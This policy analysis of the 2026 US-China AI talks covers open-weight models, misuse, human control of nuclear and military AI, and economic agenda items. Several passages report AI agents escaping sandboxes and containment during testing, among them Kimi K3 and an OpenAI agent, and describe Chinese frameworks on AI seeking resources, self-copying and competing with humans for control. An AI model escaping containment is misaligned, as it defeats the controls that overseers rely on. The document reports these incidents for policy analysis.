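MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open because Chinese developers want them to become part of the technical infrastructure at home and abroad. An American proposal to keep powerful models from criminals, Bessent's modest-sounding aim in May, would therefore require Chinese companies to change how they compete. It would require far less of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already keep their best models on their own servers.

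The main argument for raising the subject anyway is timing. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so as early as December, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those models is open-weight, a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can download it instead, and the checks on Claude's users will matter much less. The Biden administration concluded in a July 2024 report that a developer's safety controls are hard to maintain in open-weight models. If talks about non-state actors left out open weights, they would ignore one of the easiest ways for a criminal to get a powerful model.

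MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any pressure on China to restrict open models. They expect Beijing to see it as a backdoor way of restraining Chinese industry, and there is good evidence for this. On 30 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which often signals official thinking, set out conditions for the talks. The participants would have to jointly distinguish "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", Deccan Chronicle reports. Before any substantive discussion, the United States would also have to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

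Chen's essay supports the same conclusion. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, in *2026*, Chen calls for China to treat AI as a strategic industry, with security as "the baseline requirement". If even the security minister does not want to hold the industry back, foreign trade negotiators are unlikely to persuade anyone in Beijing to do it. Chen also criticised "closed-source ecosystems". Many Americans worry about a strong model that anyone can have, but Chinese officials also worry about one that only Americans and their friends can have. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasts China's public promotion of open AI with its private fear of one closed model.

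American policy weakens the request further. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States has no restrictions on open models, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them for their "geostrategic value". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why the United States treats Chinese open models as a danger and its own as an asset. The best answer would be a rule in both countries against publishing the weights of models that fail certain tests. But Trump has resisted new regulation of AI, so his officials are badly placed to offer such a rule.

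Open models also have defensive uses. Xiao writes that an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Organisations outside Project Glasswing may also have to defend themselves with open models they can download.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrower subject, which is how to make an open model safer even after strangers have altered it. Nobody has solved this problem, and Chinese developers need a solution as much as American ones do. Working on it would not require China to stop publishing models, so it is probably the only version of the subject that Beijing would accept soon. The research would not help if somebody published a dangerous model before engineers found a solution.

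### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels by mid-September. Martin noted that attacks had not yet risen in proportion. But there are documented cases of misuse. According to Anthropic, the group that included the Hunan students found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the same report described misuse by Russia-linked and other actors.

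But cyberattacks are also the form of third-party misuse that is hardest to separate from what governments do themselves. Xiao suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Such lists would be valuable mainly if intelligence services observed them, so the talks would return to what each government does to the other. Even a government that only warns its rival about a software flaw gives up the chance to exploit the flaw itself. Governments could more easily exchange warnings about criminal attacks already under way.

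The case for discussing biological weapons is mostly precautionary. Xiao includes them in a list of subjects for the talks, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue for seven years, discusses shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). None of them cites an attack in which someone used AI to make a biological weapon. But waiting for one would be poor policy, because an outbreak could spread to both countries before either government knew who was responsible.

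Biology also has a political advantage, because neither government would want terrorists to have this ability, whatever it thinks of the other's laboratories. But discussing in detail how a model might help could itself spread dangerous knowledge. Singer adds that some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be adopted worldwide and have little to do with AI models. Officials could still compare how they decide a model is too risky to release, without sharing the biological details.

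Evidence on AI-enabled fraud is thin. Before the Washington summit, ChinaTechNews thought the two governments might issue parallel statements of concern about cyber-fraud, and Xiao recommends cooperation against AI-enabled fraud, but neither gives a figure for how much AI has added to the problem. Anthropic put the cost of all cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, while cautioning that the number is hard to estimate, and much of that total has nothing to do with AI.

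Fraud is nevertheless a practical subject for early talks. It harms ordinary people in both countries, and police could handle much of the work. Scammers do not need a frontier model to write a convincing message, so officials could cooperate without first settling the dispute over open weights. For the same reason, success against fraud would do little to advance Bessent's original aim of keeping the most powerful models from terrorists.

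Xiao proposes that the two countries use compatible systems for watermarking content and recording where it came from. These tools could help investigators trace a fake video of a company director asking for money, but they could also help a government trace a political video it dislikes. The proposal covers AI-generated disinformation as well as fraud, and American officials would probably have to separate the two before they could agree to it.

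## Deciding what "human control" should cover

Both governments have endorsed human control of AI, but the phrase covers three agendas. One concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons. Another concerns how far people must take part in other military action. The broadest concerns whether anyone can stop or correct an advanced AI system that acts against its operators' wishes.

The US and China agree less firmly on broader subjects. Both governments published the same clause about nuclear weapons. The evidence for an understanding on other military action comes from one American official's television interview. Trump has offered nothing more specific than "joint guardrails" on advanced AI in general.

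### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The clause does not mention AI, but the context makes clear that it refers to AI. The sentence before it is about the risks of AI systems, and in the sentence after it the leaders stress developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

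*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the same clause but not the sentence on military AI. The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's longer account published about three and a half hours later, includes that sentence. Beijing had accepted a general duty of care over military AI, but anyone who read only the first Chinese text might think it had refused to go beyond nuclear weapons.

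Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) reported that experts were already predicting a pledge on AI in nuclear systems a year earlier, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside. In Geneva the delegations talked for seven hours, and both stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, explains in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* why the clause took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Agreeing would also separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

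China does not seem to have objected to the principle. In March 2024 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that countries should keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. Analysts in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* took this to mean that Beijing agreed with Washington, though one expected Beijing to be reluctant to say so explicitly. Nover (2024) mentions in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months.

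At a briefing in Lima, a reporter told Sullivan that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a document from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today." The exchange is in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024).

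MacCarthy and Schonander think less of the achievement. They point out that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. In their view, the governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and each would have followed it without the statement. The United States had certainly decided already, since a Biden memorandum of October 2024 prohibited using AI to get round existing launch procedures.

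Sullivan's account is compatible with this. He told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and thought they had to start somewhere. A government may well refuse to endorse a practice it already follows in a joint statement if doing so would help a rival or annoy a partner. The year of negotiation is therefore better evidence of distrust than of disagreement about whether humans should control nuclear launches.

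### What the nuclear statement leaves out

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a leader makes that decision using information from a much larger system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes nuclear command and control, which in American doctrine is the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If a country plans to launch on warning, before enemy missiles have landed, its leader may have only minutes to decide.

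Suppose an AI tool in the warning system mistook a harmless signal for an incoming missile, and a president trusted the warning and ordered a launch. A human would have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but the AI's mistake would have caused the war.

The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems to process more information faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to add AI to the American systems.

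Neither government's text of the agreement keeps AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, though some summaries, such as the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), describe it that way. The texts also don't define control, provide any way to check compliance or commit either government to another meeting. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow, and Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would continue the work.

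*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes two proposals for building on the statement from Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who also wants the dialogue to cover jobs and public health. He would extend the statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bring it into the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. He also wants China and the United States to develop it into detailed working rules for assessing and controlling risks, with red lines acceptable to both. He considers a total ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic.

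Adding countries would be difficult now. Russia has opposed this kind of language before, and an analyst quoted by GZERO Media thought Moscow might want to bargain over it together with other security issues. The Trump administration opposes any move towards global governance.

Working rules look more promising, partly because Americans have made much the same suggestion. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that experts from the two governments work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. They might agree, for example, that a person must check any AI-produced warning against a separate source before it reaches the president. Even this simple rule would require each military to reveal something about how its warning system works, which both would be reluctant to do.

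### The Shenzhen understanding on military action

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting covers much more than nuclear weapons. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne includes both statements.

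Bessent first spoke of human control over all military decisions, then only over major actions, and finally only over launching a major operation. Under the last version, a person could start an operation and leave machines to choose every target after that.

No agreed text settles which version the presidents meant. Voice of America reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes China's official record of the meeting as short and adding little detail. In the Chinese account, Xi wants AI "always under human control", but he could have meant civilian systems as easily as weapons. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

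Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Zhang had called for human control of weapons two years earlier, and in September 2026 another Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Xi would have had little difficulty agreeing with Trump on a general principle. But after Lima both governments published the same clause within a day, while after Shenzhen the public had only the account of a treasury secretary with no authority over the armed forces.

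Two words in his account need to be defined before officers can apply it. One is "major". Most people would call an invasion or a missile attack on an airbase a major operation, but specialists often worry about smaller cases. CNAS asks what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. Neither incident would obviously count as a major operation, so the understanding might not require a human to be involved in either. Yet an incident of this size, in waters where both navies operate, is a likely way for a crisis to begin.

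The word "involved" also covers very different levels of control. It could describe an officer who approves each target, one who watches a screen with the power to cancel an attack, or one who simply signs the order that sends out a hundred drones for the day. In his New York speech ten days earlier, Bessent had wanted human judgment "firmly in command", which is a stricter standard.

American rules leave similar room for interpretation. According to Kritik Bakis, a Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase critics consider too vague. A senior official can also waive the requirement and keep a system autonomous. If "involved" requires no more than the directive does, the United States could honour the Shenzhen understanding without changing anything.

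Experts disagree about whether official talks could produce better definitions. CNAS calls military AI "the most tractable issue" for the two countries, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Daniel Remler, who co-wrote its recommendation, led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* calls regulating AI in the two militaries "an almost unfathomable goal", because trust is lowest there and verification would be hardest.

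Much of this disagreement is about how ambitious the talks should be. CNAS wants the two militaries to exchange views so that each can tell an accident from an intended attack, and it would leave agreed norms and standards for later. Such exchanges need little verification, but a ban on autonomous attacks would need a lot. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but would struggle to count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. The United States would also have more to lose than China from a ban at the moment. CNAS notes that American forces have used AI in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, while China's military has not tested its ambitions for AI in war.

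Sceptics reasonably object even to the modest version because China has a poor record of complying with bilateral commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. CNAS accepts this as a reason for vigilance. But a rule about accidents is easier to keep than a promise not to spy, because a navy whose drone ship hits another vessel by mistake usually wants the other side to know it was a mistake.

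### What China says and does about loss of control

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control well before Xi made human control a theme of his speeches. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to September 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the publication of an AI safety framework. The framework did not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control.

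A year later, in 2025, the regulator expanded the scenario to include a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence that might come before the AI sought resources and power. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a newer framework warns AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

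The language has kept getting stronger. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

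There is less evidence of what China requires companies to do. The most concrete rules are joint guidelines that the internet regulator issued in May 2026 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final decision on what an agent does. China's standards also allow developers to hire outsiders to assess safety, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has done.

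Chinese developers have had failures too. In August, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got past the controls of an isolated test environment run by the British AI Security Institute. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, so enforcing even modest rules on all of them would take a lot of work.

Some companies are also pursuing the kind of AI that the regulator warns about. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who quotes both, has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI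 seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, an uncontrollable system would seem a more distant problem to them.

### Trump's refusal of new curbs

Trump gave his clearest statements on the subject in the week of Xi's state visit. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would encourage the technology, not rein it in, and he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Two days later, in a post saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

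Trump presumably meant that existing law, enforced by the Department of Justice (DOJ), is enough. That is reasonable for much misuse, because prosecutors can charge a hacker who uses AI like any other hacker, but it is a weak position on loss of control. Prosecutors could charge a company after its system had done serious harm, and the threat of charges might make companies more careful, but a court order wouldn't help engineers who can't switch a system off.

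His administration has been less consistent than his posts. After American bank executives described their banks' weaknesses to him in the spring, Bessent advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. Silicon Valley objected, and the White House assured companies that any review would be strictly voluntary, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Trump later signed an executive order that set up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. By 20 November he had announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, two months after saying publicly that the Justice Department was the only guardrail he needed.

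In the United States, warnings about loss of control have come mainly from AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI. Trump was unmoved, telling reporters in Ireland that month that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

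### Supporting control while rejecting limits

A government can endorse human control and still oppose any limit on development. Control is a condition on how people build and run AI, whereas a limit restricts how capable AI may become, or how quickly. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, compared control to a car's brakes, urging the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", and he evidently expected development to go ahead.

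A president can also endorse the principle much more easily than a limit. Nobody has defined human control of advanced AI, so endorsing it doesn't require any company to stop doing anything. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would set a specific number, and companies would have to change their plans to stay below it.

Competition makes both governments wary of such numbers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also said AI is valuable in global competition. China is behind, and a limit agreed now might keep it behind. Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally view" American initiatives to limit a capability as a trap. The state-run Global Times dismissed Anthropic's calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic.

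American officials fear the opposite trap. Remler doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims, and thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. In earlier talks on trade and cybersecurity, Beijing reached agreements that Washington came to believe had put American companies at a disadvantage. Beijing could seek another such agreement by asking for concessions on the grounds that it trails in AI.

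The distinction between control and limits, however, works only while engineers know how to control whatever they build next. If they learned to build a system far more capable than themselves before they learned to correct it, they could keep control only by waiting to build it. Neither Xi nor Trump has publicly accepted that argument. *Qiushi* came close, accepting that AI might threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown.

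### Whether China cares about control and America about misuse

The summits of 2026 seem to show that China wants to talk about control and the United States about misuse, though that reading may be too simple. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and repeated the point at the White House and in Shenzhen. Bessent's aim in May was to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists, and Trump repeatedly promised in September not to restrain the technology.

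The Geneva talks are the strongest evidence against this view. Four people who attended them told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans raised concerns about runaway AI and the Chinese dismissed them as academic. The Chinese delegation then turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan confirmed that Chinese officials at the time found loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

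The newspaper did not say which delegation its four sources belonged to, and the former officials it named were both American, so a Chinese participant might remember the day differently. But the history of the nuclear statement supports the newspaper's account. Human control was an American request in 2024, and Beijing took more than a year to agree to it.

The Chinese government did not hold a single view either. Four months after its diplomats dismissed the risk of runaway AI at a meeting in Geneva, its internet regulator published a framework that described AI competing with humans for control. The diplomats may have been protecting a negotiating position, or they may not have known what the regulator was drafting. Either explanation is a reason not to judge what China believes from a single meeting.

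Chinese officials have become more concerned since then. Sullivan thinks they feel more urgency and have a greater stake in the subject, and the successive frameworks, Xi's speeches and the *Qiushi* article support his view. The language also has diplomatic uses. Roytburg notes that Xi's words at the White House closely matched what speakers, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. Bengio wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi could appear as the responsible party while Trump was claiming that China shared his hands-off approach. The language could reflect both real concern and a desire for good publicity, and the public record doesn't show how much of each there was.

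The view is also too simple about misuse. Xi has called for joint efforts to prevent it, and China's security minister complains about it at length. On the American side, Bessent made human judgment a topic for the dialogue in November. In 2026 the governments differ mostly in what their presidents emphasize, and under Biden the emphasis was almost reversed. An agenda that treated control as China's subject and misuse as America's could be out of date after the next change of administration.

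Some parts of the loss-of-control problem would suit official talks now. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest exchanging techniques for keeping models inside safe environments and making them do what their users intend. Developers in both countries need these techniques. Kimi K3 got past a British sandbox, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to a summary published by CNAS. China already tells developers, in its guidelines of May 2026, to detect, block and recover from such behaviour. American engineers could ask their Chinese counterparts how well this works, and neither president would have to accept a limit on AI.

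## Deciding whether to include economic uses and effects

In September the two governments promised to discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks, but neither has said publicly which benefits it means. Officials who want benefits on the agenda will have to be more precise, because "economic" can refer to growth, disruption or sharing AI with poorer countries. A meeting between two governments could do more about some of these than others.

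### Growth, disruption and sharing

Growth means using AI to raise output and change how industries work. Two rival governments can do little together to promote it, since most of this work is done by companies that compete with each other. Officials could still compare how hospitals and factories have adopted AI, or agree on technical standards so that a product built for one market also works in the other.

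If the AI talks covered only risks, commercial disputes would probably go elsewhere. In November Bessent described a new Board of Trade, under which the two countries will choose $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for more favourable tariffs. He also described a Board of Investment for matters such as American companies' access to the Chinese market, Newsroom America reports. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* that the phrase "non-sensitive goods" keeps AI out of the Board of Trade. An American company that wanted to sell an AI service in China might be unable to take a problem to that board, because AI is too sensitive, or to the AI talks, because the problem is commercial.

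Disruption covers AI's effects on employment and finance. Quartz (2026) lists attacks on financial systems and upheaval in employment among the problems both countries are dealing with. A meeting on these effects could be of some use without touching either country's industrial policy, because statisticians could compare job figures and bank supervisors could tell each other about failures they had seen.

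Talks on misuse would already cover some financial harms, though, such as a gang using AI to rob a bank. If many banks relied on similar models, the models could all sell the same assets at once, and the losses could spread from the US to China. Such a crash would be a new subject for the agenda because nobody would have misused AI.

Sharing means helping poorer countries to get computing power, models and trained people. It is the topic least suited to a bilateral meeting, because those countries would not be there. Beijing and Washington could each promise money or training places, or agree not to obstruct each other's programmes, but anything more would mean making plans on other countries' behalf. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who wants the talks to concentrate on high-risk issues, also insists that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a closed club, according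 to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Chinese experts tend to prefer the United Nations for the same reason.

### Development in China's official texts

China's domestic programme is called AI Plus. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, told every province and ministry to spread AI through science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have moved fully into an intelligent economy. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, notes that there is no guidance on how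 to measure penetration.

Because of these targets, the talks will involve economic development even if it is not on the agenda. If American negotiators proposed that both countries hold back new agents until the agents passed certain tests, Chinese officials would have to consider whether their ministries could still reach 70 per cent in 2027.

China's main text for foreign audiences is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published during that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first of its 13 points cover innovation, industry, infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. The tenth is the first devoted to safety. It includes sharing information about AI safety risks and preparing emergency responses, which is close to what Bessent wants from the dialogue. The twelfth is about capacity-building, which means helping countries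 acquire skills and equipment. Under this point, leading AI countries should set up joint laboratories, run training programmes and help build data sets for developing countries.

China had already taken capacity-building to the United Nations, where in 2024 it co-sponsored a resolution that focused on helping developing countries pursue AI in a "non-discriminatory" environment, according to Project Syndicate. Chinese diplomats probably chose that word with American chip controls in mind. The action plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" can also be read as a reference to those controls.

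None of the plan's 13 points mentions employment or finance. China's official case for a wide agenda is therefore mostly about growth and sharing, and the proposal to discuss jobs comes from a scholar, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua. He treats employment as a social effect of AI that governments have to manage, and climate change and public health as global public goods that AI could help to provide. Health looks like the easier of the last two for now, because Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

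### China's new organisation

Beijing now has an institution for the sharing agenda. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was established on 16 July 2026 at a ceremony in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia.

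Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but in early August the organisation had still not settled its leadership or rules, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The day after the ceremony, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a separate plan for international cooperation. Its eight areas include the supply of data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

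WAICO is in some tension with China's support for the United Nations. The 2025 action plan described the UN as "the main channel" for helping developing countries. A year later China founded WAICO outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. The foreign ministry says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, so the two are not necessarily rivals. But WAICO makes it harder for Chinese officials to argue that only the UN can represent everyone.

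The organisation also weakens the case for raising the subject with Washington, because China can use it to share models and training with Ethiopia in Shanghai without American permission. MacCarthy and Schonander want the Chinese organisation and the American-led coalition on AI rules discussed at a G7 meeting to proceed separately from the bilateral talks, if they proceed at all.

### The case for a narrow agenda

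MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the dialogue to a short list of risks that experts can approach as technical problems, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models that could cause catastrophic failures in critical infrastructure. Employment doesn't fit this list, because engineers can test whether a model helps someone break into a computer before they release it, but they can't test how many accountants it will put out of work.

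People who argue that a wide agenda crowds out technical work usually cite the Geneva talks. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recalled in May that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. American officials had tried to prevent a broader conversation. One said beforehand that the meeting would not focus on promoting "any form of technical collaboration" or on cooperating in frontier research, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). That excluded much of the growth agenda.

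The Chinese delegation was more mixed than Carnegie's description suggests. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency alongside the diplomats. Beijing may have sent people who could discuss AI's development, only to find that the Americans had not come to discuss it. In that case, the meeting still went badly, but the narrow agenda was partly to blame, along with the Chinese wish for a broad one.

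A veteran American diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed over unrelated issues. A general agenda item on benefits could easily lead to the same problems, because almost any complaint about trade is also a complaint about lost benefits.

Better preparation might help. An article in China-US Focus, an online magazine, also says that the two sides have expected different things and that their dialogue tends to stall over technology restrictions. It recommends preliminary meetings, official or unofficial, to settle each side's main objectives. Such meetings would suit a broad agenda as well as a narrow one, provided each subject had its own purpose and time.

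Another argument for narrow talks is that broad talks would give Beijing a platform. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. If sharing were on the bilateral agenda, Chinese officials could make Pakistan's argument directly to the Americans, then tell WAICO members that Washington had agreed to discuss it.

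This objection is weaker than the one about dilution. China already hosts a world AI conference every year and leads an organisation with at least 37 members. A closed meeting between officials would add little to China's audience, especially if the two governments agreed on what each could publish afterwards.

### American interest in wider talks

The Trump administration has not kept to the narrow position. It accepted the word "benefits" and discussed AI at the same meetings in New York as trade and rare earths, so American officials can hardly object in principle to discussing AI alongside economic subjects.

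Bessent went further before those meetings. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote a statement in which he was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He did not explain "bifurcation", but it suggests a split in which American and Chinese AI run on different chips, follow different standards and serve different customers. Companies would then have to build some products twice, and a poorer country might have to choose a side. He may also have been thinking of safety practices, since he expected the discussions to cover both open-weight and closed models.

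In his November speech Bessent spoke of preventing a "misunderstanding" between the two systems, rather than avoiding a bifurcation, as he had earlier. The change may be a speechwriter's, but it narrows the subject. Officials can reduce misunderstanding by talking more often, but preventing a split would require decisions about trade and standards. Bessent had not dropped the broader idea, since he also said in the speech that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple".

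His concern for American banks is weaker evidence for an economic agenda, because in the spring he was worried about deliberate attacks. It would support a separate item on finance only if he were also worried about unintended failures.

American specialists discussed the dialogue with China and the economics of AI at separate events on the same day in October. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a Brookings panel on the dialogue and two Peterson Institute for International Economics events on AI and the economy. The Brookings speakers recommended technical exchanges, safety testing and communication about incidents. At one of the Peterson events, the economist Anton Korinek said that if growth speeds up, sharing out the gains will be harder than achieving them. Nobody in the article proposed adding this problem to the bilateral agenda. A Chinese state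 newspaper would have had good reason to report such a proposal.

### Strategic advantage or economic gain

An Economist article that ChinaTechNews republished in September offers a general explanation for the disagreement over scope. According to the article, America has always seen AI as a potential tool for strategic advantage, while China more often frames it as a tool for economic gain.

American documents fit this fairly well. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan praised open models for their geostrategic value, although a freely available model is also a commercial product that helps small companies. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Bessent gave a similar reason in September, saying that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China. His concern for innovation has an economic side too. Lawder reports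 that he told CNBC in May that the government did not want to "stifle innovation" and wanted the most innovation with the highest level of safety. But he said this while explaining why America had to keep its lead.

The Chinese half of the contrast is less convincing. AI Plus is an economic programme, but the State Council listed "security and controllability" among its general requirements. When China's security minister wrote about AI in September, he focused on threats such as political rumours and cyber weapons, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese authorities have also discussed limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, according to Quartz. Chinese companies would lose customers under such limits, so a government interested mainly in economic gain would be unlikely to consider them.

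ABC News contrasts China's effort to get its cheaper models adopted widely around the world with the American drive for the most advanced ones. China's approach serves both aims. If hospitals in a dozen countries run on Chinese models, Chinese companies gain customers and Beijing gains influence. The Economist's verb, "frames", fits because the two governments differ more in how they present AI than in what they want from it. American negotiators would be unwise to treat a Chinese proposal on development as harmless because it is about economics, or to dismiss it as a trick because it also serves China's strategy.

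### One agenda item written three ways

AI's effect on employment is probably the most promising economic subject for the talks, because both countries have the problem and neither can blame the other for most of it. How much they could achieve would depend on the tasks set for officials in the agenda.

The most modest version of the item might read: "The two sides will exchange yearly figures on the use of AI and on employment, by industry." This would require statisticians and a shared definition of AI use. China's penetration rate could not be used until somebody explained how to measure it. Privacy would be less of an obstacle than in most data exchanges. *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion*, from the Washington think tank ICAS, notes that both countries have security concerns about personal and biometric information, but a table of industry totals would contain no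 such information.

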